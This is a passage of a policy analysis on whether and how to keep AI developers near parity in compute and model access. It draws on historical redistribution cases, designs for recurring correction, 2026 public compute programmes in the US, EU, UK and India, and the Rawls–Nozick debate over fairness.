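A fixed yearly budget does somewhat better because it buys newer chips. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, so after three years the same sum buys 3.3 times as much compute. That is still 1/38 of what a frontier run uses by then, and about what one used nine months after the programme began.

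| Grant | Frontier growth per year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stock of chips | 5-fold | 1/5 | 1/125 | 1/3,125 |
| Fixed yearly budget | 5-fold | 1/3.4 | 1/38 | 1/426 |
| Fixed stock of chips | 2.5-fold | 1/2.5 | 1/16 | 1/98 |
| Fixed yearly budget | 2.5-fold | 1/1.7 | 1/4.7 | 1/13 |
| Fixed share of frontier compute | Any | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The budget in the table has to rise with inflation, because the 1.49 figure is in constant dollars. The budget pays for one year's computing at a time. A developer that bought chips and kept all the old ones running would have more computing power, but never more than about three times as much, because each year's purchase is about 1.5 times as powerful as the last.

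The estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's range is 4- to 6-fold a year for growth in training compute and 1.36- to 1.66-fold a year for growth in performance per dollar. At the extremes of these ranges, the fixed budget would buy between 1/14 and 1/86 of the frontier's training compute after three years.

Growth could also slow. The largest developers can't forever outpace total AI chip sales, which, measured in computing power, grow at the 2.5-fold rate in the table. Epoch AI adds that speeding up chip production would require dramatic economic changes, as AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. A smaller slowdown could come sooner. Frontier training runs have become 1.4 times as long each year, but runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and Epoch AI expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would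 fall to about 3.6-fold a year, and after three years the fixed stock would supply 1/46 of the frontier and the fixed budget 1/14. Developers might offset this slowdown by adding chips faster.

A grant defined as a fixed share of frontier compute keeps its recipient equally close to the frontier however fast compute grows, but it costs more each year. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, so a share that cost $100 million at first would cost $4.3 billion a year three years later. The grant is therefore a recurring measure, because the sponsor has to pay for it every year even though it was promised only once.

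All these figures assume that the developer adds nothing of its own. A successful one would earn money and buy more chips, though it would have to raise its spending about 3.4-fold a year to keep up. If it can't, the grant may still buy time. A transfer doesn't change λ in the gap equation, but where λ is positive, reducing the gap from x₀ to x₁ sets the process back by

ln(x₀/x₁) / λ

Cutting a rival's lead from 50% to 5% gains about 15 years if λ is 0.14 per year, but about four if λ is 0.5, the top of Sytsma's range.

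A grant of chips can bring a developer lasting benefits even if it doesn't keep the developer equal to the frontier. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months, and the developer can use them, its original chips will achieve about 23 times as much after three years as they did at first. On a measure with a maximum score, the developer might even come close to the frontier, although it would have 1/125 of the frontier's compute.

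### Shares that could be sold

A 1% share of a company stays 1% as the company grows. But ownership can still become concentrated, as it did after Czechoslovakia and Russia gave their citizens nearly equal claims on state-owned industry in the early 1990s.

Any adult in Czechoslovakia could buy a booklet of 1,000 points for about a week's wages and bid for shares in some 1,500 companies. In the Czech Republic, almost half of state-owned enterprises were privatised within two years, according to *Institutional Investors in the Czech Voucher Privatisation* (Šuterová, 2020). Few people could tell which companies were worth owning, so most gave their points to new investment funds, which collected about 70% of all points in the first wave.

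The law generally limited a fund to 20% of any one company, but 20% could be enough to dominate it. If 10,000 people each owned 0.008% of a company and one fund owned the remaining 20%, more than 2,500 of the small owners would have to vote together to outvote the fund. Small shareholders also had little legal protection. Critics accused fund managers of "tunnelling", or moving a company's assets into businesses the managers controlled. Šuterová tested the funds' returns against a standard model of risk and return and concluded that tunnelling was less extensive than critics claimed.

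Russians could sell their vouchers for cash, and many did. The scheme also let workers and managers buy a majority of their own company's shares on favourable terms. Most companies chose that option, and insiders ended up with about two thirds of the shares on average.

Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, in *Voucher privatization*, argue that politics largely dictated the design of both programmes, and that a politically feasible programme could still be good for economic efficiency. Some concentration of ownership was desirable for efficiency, because an owner with 20% of a company has a reason to supervise its managers, while an owner with 0.008% has almost none. But the same concentration defeats a programme meant to keep people equal.

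Compute credits that developers could resell would probably end up with the largest developers. If a batch of credits is worth $1 million to a small developer and $3 million to the leader, both gain from a sale at $2 million. Research programmes usually forbid resale, and a compute programme could do the same. But a small developer without the engineers to manage a large cluster might hand its credits to a bigger partner, much as Czech citizens handed their voucher points to investment funds, or the leader could buy the small developer outright.

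### A windfall in Georgia

If having a lead helps people extend it, a lead gained by chance should grow. The US state of Georgia gave thousands of people such a lead in 1832, when it distributed land by lottery. The land belonged to the Cherokee, whom the authorities expelled in 1838 on the forced march known as the Trail of Tears. Black people and Native Americans could not take part, but nearly every white man in the state did.

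Officials put about 85,000 names in one drum. In another they put slips for 18,309 parcels of 160 acres, with enough blanks to match the number of names, and then drew from both drums at once. A winner paid $18 to register his claim and could sell it without ever seeing the land. The lottery gave people the same chance, but they became unequal once some of them had won land.

In *Up from Poverty?*, Bleakley and Ferrie (2012) used the 1850 census to find 14,306 men who had probably been eligible for the lottery, and matched 1,758 of them to the list of winners. Eighteen years after the lottery, the winners owned about $750 more in land and slaves than the others. That was close to the median wealth and to the value of a parcel in 1850, roughly $460 to $720 by their estimate. On average, the windfall had roughly kept its value, as if λ were near zero.

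The gain was close to nothing at the 25th percentile, about $200 at the median, and over $500 around the 75th percentile. The poorest third of winners were as poor as the poorest third of losers, and wealth was more unequal among winners.

This counts against the theory of a poverty trap, in which poor people have profitable investments available but lack the money to start. In that case, a windfall should have helped the poorest most, and 160 acres was more than enough for a small farm. Bleakley and Ferrie considered other explanations:

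- Poor winners might have failed to collect their prizes, but by 1838 winners at nearly every level of wealth had claimed about half of their parcels.
- Bad luck might have wiped out the winnings of the poorest. That would have taken a risk of about 15% a year, enough to ruin four in five of them within a decade. Only about a quarter of the very poor in 1850 had $100 or less in 1860.

They think it more likely that people differed in the skills and patience needed to hold on to wealth. But the study compares whole groups and can't show what would have happened to each winner without the prize. Some men who would have been poor may have become rich, while an equal number who would have been rich became poor.

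In *Shocking Behavior*, Bleakley and Ferrie (2016) followed the families for nearly fifty years. Winners had slightly more children but did not send them to school more often. In 1870, the winners' sons were not measurably richer than the losers' sons. If the winners had divided the prize among their children, each child would have had about $140 more. Bleakley and Ferrie can't firmly rule out a gain of that size, but they can rule out a larger one. The sons' wealth was no different in 1860 either, so the end of slavery does not explain the result. The winners' grandchildren were no more literate than the losers' and slightly less likely to be in school.

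In the same families, a father with 10% more wealth typically had a son with 1.3% to 2.8% more. Families passed on advantages, but a chance gain in money was apparently not enough to create them.

The 1832 Georgia land lottery therefore gives little support to the idea that any lead in wealth tends to grow. It also suggests that equal grants won't equalise recipients who differ in skill, and that the weakest developers may keep the least of what they receive. Neither finding carries over easily to AI. A Georgia farmer sold his cotton at the market price however much land his neighbour had, whereas an AI developer with a better model can take a competitor's customers. Land left idle in 1832 was also still worth having in 1850, but a chip won't be worth having after 18 years.

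### Land with a ceiling

South Korea and Taiwan redistributed farmland around 1950 and also limited how much anyone could own. Under South Korea's reform, the state bought land that owners did not farm themselves, along with anything above about three hectares per household. It sold this land to tenants for one and a half times a year's main crop, payable over five years. The state paid landlords in bonds, which lost much of their value to wartime inflation. Many other landlords knew the reform was coming and had already sold directly to their tenants. The share of land farmed by tenants fell from about two thirds at the end of the Second World War to less than a tenth by the early 1950s.

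Taiwan's 1953 law let landlords keep about three hectares of average rice paddy. The government paid them for the rest, 70% in bonds and 30% in shares of four state companies. There was no comparable limit on how many shares a person could own. Many small landlords soon sold theirs cheaply, and a few wealthy families built up large holdings. Farmland ownership stayed widely spread, but share ownership became concentrated, as it later did with the Czech and Russian vouchers.

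The ceilings were only part of the reason the reforms lasted. The new owners had the skills to work the land, since most had already been farming it, and they had good reasons to keep it. The ceilings did prevent a successful farmer or a rich outsider from legally buying up a whole district when harvests failed. Officials had to enforce them continuously by registering plots and refusing sales, so the reforms were partly a standing rule and not just a one-time allocation. Even in South Korea, leasing became common again as families moved to the cities, and the government relaxed the ceiling in the 1990s.

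South Korea's land reform made farms equal, but not the rest of the economy. In the decades that followed, a few family-run conglomerates came to dominate the country's industry. Customers, data and researchers could likewise become concentrated even if chips were divided equally.

A compute ceiling would also limit what people can produce more than a land ceiling does. A farmer with three hectares can grow the same rice as one with thirty, though at a higher cost per ton, while a developer limited to a small amount of compute may be unable to train a frontier model at all.

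### Opening Bell's patents

An invention can be shared without taking it away from its owner. In January 1956, the US government settled an antitrust case against AT&T's Bell System, which ran most of the country's telephone network and made over 90% of its telephone equipment. The government had wanted to split off the manufacturing company, Western Electric, but accepted a decree that barred Bell from any business except telecommunications. The decree also let other companies use all of Bell's existing patents for free, except for three large companies that already had licensing deals with Bell. Bell could charge reasonable royalties for later patents.

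The decree opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents then in force. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect by counting how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's. It compared 4,533 of Bell's patents with about 70,000 others of the same age, in the same field and with the same number of earlier citations. The two groups were cited at similar rates until 1954. Between 1955 and 1960, other companies cited Bell's patents 17% more than they would have without the decree. The three exempt companies did not cite them more, which makes it unlikely that the increase came from Bell's patents becoming more useful at that time.

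Start-ups and individual inventors gained most. Citations from young, small companies and individuals rose 32%, compared with 6% from everyone else. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, credited the antitrust suit with allowing the commercial semiconductor industry to start.

The difference in citations disappeared around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired and comparable patents became free to use too. The wider benefit lasted longer. Fields that contained the opened patents produced 25% more patents in the first five years than similar fields without them, and the increase continued afterwards.

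Telecommunications, Bell's own market, was the exception. About 42% of the opened patents were in this field, but Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in follow-on innovation there. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A rival could now use Bell's technology for free but had almost nobody to sell to. In the version published in 2020, Watzinger and colleagues also found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Bell remained dominant in its own market for decades, and the government broke it up in 1984 after another antitrust case.

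Bell also seems to have delayed some patents past the cut-off date, because a patent published after the decree could still earn royalties. From early 1955, when Bell probably knew the outline of the settlement, its pending patents took longer to be published than comparable ones. A one-time order to publish AI models would create the same incentive. If it covered every model released before January, a company would have good reason to hold its next one until then.

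Publishing a model's weights is more like the Bell decree than a grant of chips is, because the owner keeps its copy and others can build on theirs. The advantage of having the weights fades, as it does with patents, but probably in much less than the 17 years a US patent then lasted. The Bell case suggests that the gains would go mainly to companies in markets the model's owner does not control, such as a start-up making hospital software. A direct rival would still have to win customers from an owner that may also control their office software or operating system.

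The decree also had two advantages that a similar order for AI might lack. First, Bell was a regulated monopoly whose profits depended little on its patents, so losing them gave it little reason to cut research. Second, the decree kept Bell out of the new industries that its patents helped create. Without such a ban, an AI company could watch which start-ups succeeded with its published model and then enter their markets with a newer one.

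## What repeated intervention would involve, and the arguments over it

The Bell decree was a single court order, but its ban on entering other industries bound the company for almost thirty years. Most ways of keeping AI developers equal would likewise require somebody to keep acting after the first day. Five designs cover most of the options:

| Design | Effect on the gap | What officials have to keep doing |
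|---|---|---|
| Recurring grant | Narrows it, by less each year | Pay |
| Share of compute indexed to the frontier | Holds the recipient's compute at a fixed ratio | Measure the frontier and pay a rising bill |
| Duty to supply on equal terms | Closes the gap in model access but not in compute | Check prices, quality and release dates |
| Tax or limit on holdings | Slows the leader | Audit compute and revise the rates or limits |
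| Correction triggered by a measured gap | Resets it when it gets too large | Measure the gap, and act when it passes the threshold |

### What each design requires

A sponsor who promises a grant of compute equal to 10% of that used in each year's largest training run has to know how large that run was. Leading developers rarely publish the figure, so such a grant needs a law that makes them report it. The size of the largest run could also become a poor guide to frontier capability. If developers moved compute from pre-training to inference, the largest run might stop growing while the best models kept improving.

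Under a duty to supply, a model's owner and its rivals can face the same price but bear different costs. Suppose a model costs its owner $2 per million tokens to run, and the owner charges everyone $8, including its own research team. The team's $8 goes back to the same company, so the company bears only the $2 running cost, while a rival pays the full $8. To make the terms equal, a regulator would have to hold the price close to cost or separate the research team from the business that sells access.

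Quality is harder to check than price. The entrepreneur Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen some answers when users appeared to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed it after researchers objected. With every release, a regulator would have to test whether rivals get the same model as the owner's staff.

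Taxes can change the feedback itself. Suppose a tax on compute slows the leader's growth in proportion to its lead. The gap equation becomes dx/dt = (λ − θ)x, where θ is the strength of the tax, and parity is stable once θ exceeds λ. If λ is 0.1 and θ is 0.15, the gap halves about every 14 years.

The slowdown need not be drastic. When the leader has twice the follower's compute, x is 0.69, so a levy of strength 0.15 reduces the leader's annual logarithmic growth by about 0.10. A leader that would have grown fivefold a year then grows about 4.5-fold. If λ is 0.5, θ has to be above 0.5, and the same leader would grow less than about 3.5-fold. Nobody knows what tax rates would produce these slowdowns. A fixed limit on compute is simpler, but regulators would have to keep raising it or the frontier would eventually stall.

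A correction triggered by a set gap between developers requires little intervention while they stay close, so it suits a world where parity may be stable. Its weakness is that the gap is hard to measure. In Epoch AI's data, open models were four, six or seven months behind closed ones in early 2026, depending on the method, so a five-month trigger would have fired under two methods but not the third. Developers could also influence the measurement, since a leader could keep its best model in-house and a follower could delay a release to qualify for help.

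### How often someone would have to act

If a correction leaves the leader ahead by a ratio r, and the next correction comes when the ratio reaches R, the time between them is

T = ln(ln R / ln r) / λ

A 10% lead is a gap of 0.095 in natural logarithms, and a twofold lead is a gap of 0.693, which is 7.3 times as large. If the logarithmic gap grows at a rate λ of 0.1 a year, a 10% lead becomes twofold in ln 7.3 / 0.1, or about 20 years. If λ is 0.5, it takes about four years.

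| λ (per year) | From a 10% lead to a 50% lead | From a 10% lead to a twofold lead | From a 1% lead to a twofold lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.5 years | 20 years | 42 years |
| 0.2 | 7.2 years | 10 years | 21 years |
| 0.5 | 2.9 years | 4.0 years | 8.5 years |
| 1.0 | 1.4 years | 2.0 years | 4.2 years |

More thorough corrections can be less frequent, since reducing the lead to 1% instead of 10% slightly more than doubles the wait until the next one. Small corrections also work if they come often enough. A yearly correction stops the gap from growing if it closes at least a fraction 1 − e^(−λ) of the gap, which is about 10% when λ is 0.1 and 39% when λ is 0.5.

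Delays make a trigger less useful. If a new data centre takes 18 months to open and λ is 0.5, a twofold gap that triggers action will have grown to 4.3-fold by the time the chips start running. To keep the gap below twofold, officials would have to order the data centre when the lead was only 39%. If λ is 0.1, a twofold gap grows only to about 2.2-fold over the same delay. This growth during the delay is one reason early measures did better than late ones in much of Sytsma's modelling.

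Random differences in growth would require corrections even without feedback. In the earlier example of two developers whose growth varies independently by 30% a year, a twofold gap opens after about 2.7 years on average (0.69² / 0.18, treating the shocks as continuous). If λ is −0.5, the gap tends to close by itself, but the same shocks still keep it above twofold about a tenth of the time. A sponsor might then wait, or help a developer that would otherwise run out of money before the gap closed.

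All these intervals apply only if the developers would otherwise keep pace with each other. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would fall to half the frontier's compute in about five months if frontier compute grew fivefold a year.

### Public compute at the end of 2026

The largest public compute programmes in the United States, Europe, Britain and India mostly lend chips to researchers and small companies, and don't try to keep a group of developers equal.

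The US National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which connects researchers, teachers and students with computing power, data and models. The pilot began in January 2024 and was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making it permanent, according to Government Executive (2026). It served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). NSF has also awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre that will run a national portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply the computing. NSF counts more than 25 private-sector partners. It aims to provide adequate research capacity because many researchers and educators lack the tools to study AI and train students.

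EuroHPC, a partnership between the EU and participating countries, oversees 19 "AI factories", which combine supercomputers with support for users. Start-ups and small companies that work on AI can use them free for innovation, while other companies can pay for commercial use, according to LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories*. Projects that need more than 50,000 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one hour on one AI chip) can get them for at most a year, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*. The Council of the European Union acknowledged in *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) that even the most advanced AI factories would mainly be able to develop "middle-range" models.

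The same regulation provides for gigafactories, which could develop and run very large models. None exists yet. EuroHPC JU invited companies, public bodies and investors to bid in groups to build up to seven (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). Four would have at least 75,000 AI processors each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Bids for the larger sites were due on December 3, 2026, but EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for the smaller sites to February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026).

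The winners of the EU's AI gigafactories call will have up to 18 months after signing to open their sites. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow about 11-fold in that time. Most of the public money is also uncertain. Based on the project limits in the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), the EU plans to contribute up to €1 billion in a first phase and €4 billion in a second. Member states would match both amounts. Open Future notes that only the first €1 billion is a firm EU commitment, because the rest depends on the next long-term EU budget.

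Public users would also get only part of each site. The EU may pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and it gets computing time in proportion to what it pays. If member states paid another 17%, public users would get the equivalent of about 34,000 processors at a site with 100,000. They would have this access for at least five years, and longer if the operator substantially upgraded the equipment. Small companies could use the EU's share free for their own innovation. The EU could also give free time to projects that develop open frontier models, so gigafactories come closest to aiming at the frontier.

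Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives UK researchers, small and medium-sized companies, and public bodies free access to its computers. According to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, the programme aims to correct an acute shortage of specialised public compute for research and development, and its largest computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the government plans to increase AIRR's capacity 20-fold between 2025 and 2030, but expects demand for frontier compute to rise 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. If both figures are right, AIRR's capacity will fall 500-fold relative to frontier demand. The government also promises multi-year funding and regular replacement of old systems, because most of Britain's public research computers were within 18 months of the end of their lives when the roadmap came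 out.

The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees, a little over $1 billion, for five years from March 2024. It had more than 45,000 GPUs by June 2026, and 237 projects had used its subsidised compute by August, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026). Start-ups, small companies, researchers and government agencies can apply. They pay around 65 rupees (about 70 US cents) an hour for each GPU, which Business Standard (2026) describes as well below international prices. India's Press Information Bureau presents the scheme as a way to open AI development to more than a few large institutions. The scheme has produced models, but not at the frontier. EKA-1, which a Bengaluru start-up built with the mission's support, has 26 billion parameters and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens. Training it took at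 most about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The largest models had passed 10^26 operations, around eighty times as many, in 2025.

Individual grants are much smaller than the programmes' totals suggest. The table shows how many chips, running day and night, would supply the largest grant under each of four schemes.

| Scheme | Most GPU hours | Time limit | Chips running nonstop |
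|---|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway | 10,000 | 3 months | 5 |
| UK Rapid Access | 20,000 | 3 months | 9 |
| EU Fast Lane | 50,000 | 3 months | 23 |
| UK open access call, 2026 | 1.4 million | 12 months | 160 |

The EU limit comes from EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, and the largest UK limit comes from the UK government's *AI open access call*. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 1.4 million chip-hours give about 2 × 10^24 operations, half of what Epoch AI estimates it took to train DeepSeek's R1. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about a year and a half.

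Private clusters are far larger. Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. Britain plans to spend £750 million on a new supercomputer that will need 20 to 30 megawatts when complete, by 2029/30, according to *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT). That is about 3% of Colossus 2's current power. At a rough 2 kilowatts per processor, including cooling, a gigafactory with 100,000 processors would draw about a fifth as much power as Colossus 2. All seven gigafactories together would draw more than Colossus 2, but their capacity would be spread across at least seven countries and shared among many users.

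### Whether fairness requires continual correction

In *The Basic Structure as Subject*, an essay from the 1970s, the philosopher John Rawls argued that a fair starting point is not enough to keep a society fair. Even if every agreement people make is free and fair, the combined results can eventually leave some with so much more wealth and opportunity that later agreements are no longer fair. Rawls thought no workable set of rules for individuals could prevent this, since people can't foresee the combined effects of everyone's choices. He proposed a division of labour in which individuals follow simple rules, such as keeping contracts, while background institutions, such as taxes on income and inheritance, keep correcting the overall result.

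AI development could easily follow this pattern. A customer buys the best model, an engineer takes the best job offer, and an investor backs the company most likely to win. Each choice is reasonable, yet together they may leave a new developer with no realistic way to enter the market. But Rawls was concerned with fairness between citizens, not companies. His argument supports keeping developers equal only if inequality between them harms citizens, for instance by giving one company great political influence or control over tools that everyone needs.

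Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known argument against such corrections. He asks readers to start from whatever distribution of money they think is just, perhaps an equal one. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from each ticket. A million people pay to watch him in one season, and he earns $250,000, far more than anyone else has. If everyone was entitled to their money at the start and freely gave some of it to Chamberlain, Nozick sees nothing unjust in the result. A government that wanted to maintain equality would have to keep forbidding such payments or keep taking the money back.

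In a close parallel with AI, five developers start with equal compute, and a million people freely choose to pay one of them $20 a month. That developer receives $240 million a year that the others don't, and a rule that kept the five equal would have to undo the effect of those customers' choices.

Rawls and Nozick agree that people's free choices will upset an equal distribution, but they disagree about whether a government may restore it. Rawls denied that his principles meant capricious interference with private deals, because people can plan around taxes announced in advance. Chamberlain, for example, would know the tax rate before he signed. This answers the charge of arbitrary interference better than the charge of coercion, since Nozick thought that taxing earnings from work is on a par with forced labour, however predictable the tax is.

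In a 1977 reply to Nozick, the philosopher G. A. Cohen pointed out that even though the ticket buyers consented, people who never went to a game have a complaint if Chamberlain's wealth gives him power over them. This argument applies well to AI, because a company that gets far ahead could affect people who never paid for its model.

Even Nozick accepted some limits on property. He thought that someone who owned the only water hole in a desert could not charge whatever he liked, but that a researcher who invented a drug could sell it only on his own terms, because he left others no worse off than if he had never invented it. A frontier model is more like the drug. Chips and electricity are a little more like the water hole when one company buys most of the supply, though chipmakers can make more chips. So even on Nozick's view there may be a case for limiting how much scarce compute one developer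 reserves, but hardly any for forcing it to sell its model.

### Incentives, lobbying and cost

Removing every lead could discourage the investment that produces better models. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to spend $1 billion on a training run that would bring in $1.3 billion, $400 million of which depends on being ahead of its rivals. If a government always removed the lead at once, the revenue would fall to $900 million and the developer wouldn't go ahead. If it removed only half of that $400 million, the revenue would be $1.1 billion and the run would still be profitable. A policy that lets leaders keep part of a lead, or keep it for a year or two, would therefore discourage less investment than one that enforces constant equality.

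How much society loses also depends on where the $400 million comes from. When the developer spends less, the public loses little if most of that money comes from customers who would otherwise have bought a nearly identical model from a rival, but it could lose a lot if the money comes from abilities that no other model has. A follower that expects a rescue also has less reason to catch up by itself. If only part of the gap is closed, both leader and follower still have something to gain from better work.

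Companies can also shape a programme to their advantage. Leading developers and chipmakers know more than officials about how to measure a gap or which hardware to buy, and governments already depend on them. NAIRR's partners include OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give gigafactory builders access to hardware. EU ministers recognised some of the risk, and the regulation requires stronger conflict-of-interest safeguards when a supplier joins the group that runs a gigafactory.

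A one-time allocation still invites lobbying, because companies have one very valuable decision to fight over. Repeated decisions give them more chances to lobby but also give officials chances to fix mistakes. Procedures can also limit applicants' influence over the outcome. In the UK's 2026 open access call, applicants reviewed one another's proposals in separate pools, so that nobody could improve their own chances by marking down a rival. Strong proposals competing for the last of the chips could go into a partly random draw.

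The fiscal objection is that governments are buying compute, which would get cheaper anyway. Sahdev (2026) makes this case in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, which objects to spending over 40% of the IndiaAI budget on compute. Chips are out of date within a few years, and Sahdev thinks a subsidy mostly buys a head start of a few years. He would rather fund data in India's many languages, which no foreign company is about to make cheap. The argument is strong for a hospital or university that needs a fixed level of capability, but weaker for a developer competing at the frontier, where a head start of a few years can decide whether it survives.

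But moving that fast is expensive. India's five-year compute budget is about half a billion dollars, while Konwinski puts the full cost of training one new frontier model in the billions. Start-up executives, researchers and cloud specialists told Business Standard that subsidised compute was an important step but unlikely to close India's capability gap by itself.

### More developers with dangerous models

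Each additional frontier developer is another organisation that could lose control of a dangerous model or let someone steal it. If each had, as a made-up figure, a 2% chance of a serious failure each year, and failures were independent, the chance of at least one in a year would be 2% with one developer, about 10% with five and 18% with ten. The risk would also rise with the number of developers at any similar figure. This worry is also a reason for the restrictions on models such as Mythos.

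Konwinski takes the risks seriously but thinks concentrating access is the wrong response. He argues that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and that AI needs the same. This argument is persuasive for flaws that outsiders can find and developers can then fix, but less so when the same access lets someone cause harm before anyone has a fix, as with an unrestricted model that finds software flaws.

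Recurring access also has a safety advantage over permanent transfers. A duty to supply is less risky than handing over weights, because the owner can still cut off an abuser. Compute grants are riskier because they create new frontier developers, but the sponsor can make each payment depend on a safety inspection. A sponsor that gives chips once can't impose that condition later.

### Enough access instead of equal access

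In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that it matters morally whether people have enough, not whether they have the same. On this view, someone with plenty has no serious complaint merely because a neighbour has more, and a government should ensure that people and researchers have adequate access to AI but not worry about gaps above that level.

Marciniak takes a similar position on research, although his article is about concentration. He claims only that universities are entitled to enough compute to test companies' claims, identify risks and develop alternatives without depending on the companies they study. Konwinski wants a large publicly backed research commons but accepts that it won't match the budgets of the biggest private laboratories. He thinks the smaller budget might even lead its researchers to methods that richer laboratories overlook.

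Sufficiency is far cheaper when the level stays fixed. With the growth figures used earlier, performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold a year and better algorithms contribute a further 2.8-fold gain, so the cost of training to a given level falls about fourfold a year. A programme that costs $100 million in its first year could provide the same capability for about $1.4 million three years later. A share of frontier compute that also started at $100 million would by then cost about $4.3 billion a year, if training costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year as Epoch AI estimates. The cost of the fixed level might fall somewhat more slowly for a small developer, which may not get all of the algorithmic progress.

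It is hard to decide how much access is enough, because for some purposes the amount needed changes over time. A tenant who wants to understand a lease needs a fixed level of capability. A university group that wants to reproduce a frontier training run at one hundredth of its scale will need five times as much compute next year if frontier runs grow fivefold. A public body that tests new models may need little compute for training, but it needs access to each model and enough chips to run demanding tests. Britain's roadmap guarantees dedicated compute for AISI, which is a sufficiency policy for work whose requirements keep changing.

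If customers compare a company's model with the best on sale, the company needs a nearly equal model to compete. A sufficiency policy would not help it keep up, and it might fail. Defenders of the policy can accept this failure if several other developers remain and the public still has good access. If only one developer remained, people might have enough AI but still depend on that company to keep providing it.

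### Rules that someone has to keep up to date

A duty to supply or a progressive tax is hard to classify as one intervention or many. A legislature votes for it once, and companies can plan around it from then on. But it soon has little effect without inspectors, reports and penalties. The South Korean land ceiling likewise depended on constant enforcement.

Rules for AI need more revision than a limit on land, because their thresholds go out of date. Suppose a law passed in April 2025 had imposed a duty to supply on every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kumar and Manning counted two such models at the time and forecast 81 by the end of 2028. Without an update, a rule meant for the two most powerful models would cover dozens, many well behind the frontier. The law could instead have covered models trained with at least a tenth of the operations used in the largest training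 run. That threshold would have adjusted by itself, but a regulator would still have had to measure the largest run every year.

A rule that adjusts by formula does not need a new vote each time and gives lobbyists fewer chances to influence it, but it is harder to correct when the formula is wrong. For example, a duty tied to training compute would miss a model whose lead came from post-training, and the company that owned the model would have good reason to oppose changing the formula.

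The gigafactory regulation, which the EU adopted in January 2026, already combines a single decision with repeated correction. Operators must submit an audit and data on the use of the EU's computing time by January 31 each year. EuroHPC's governing board must monitor how that time is divided between types of user, and take corrective action whenever the shares become significantly unbalanced compared with demand. This duty covers the balance between users of a public computer. A version for frontier access would have to cover the gap between small developers and the frontier, with a numerical threshold in place of "significantly" and a measure of the gap that the leading companies couldn't easily manipulate.
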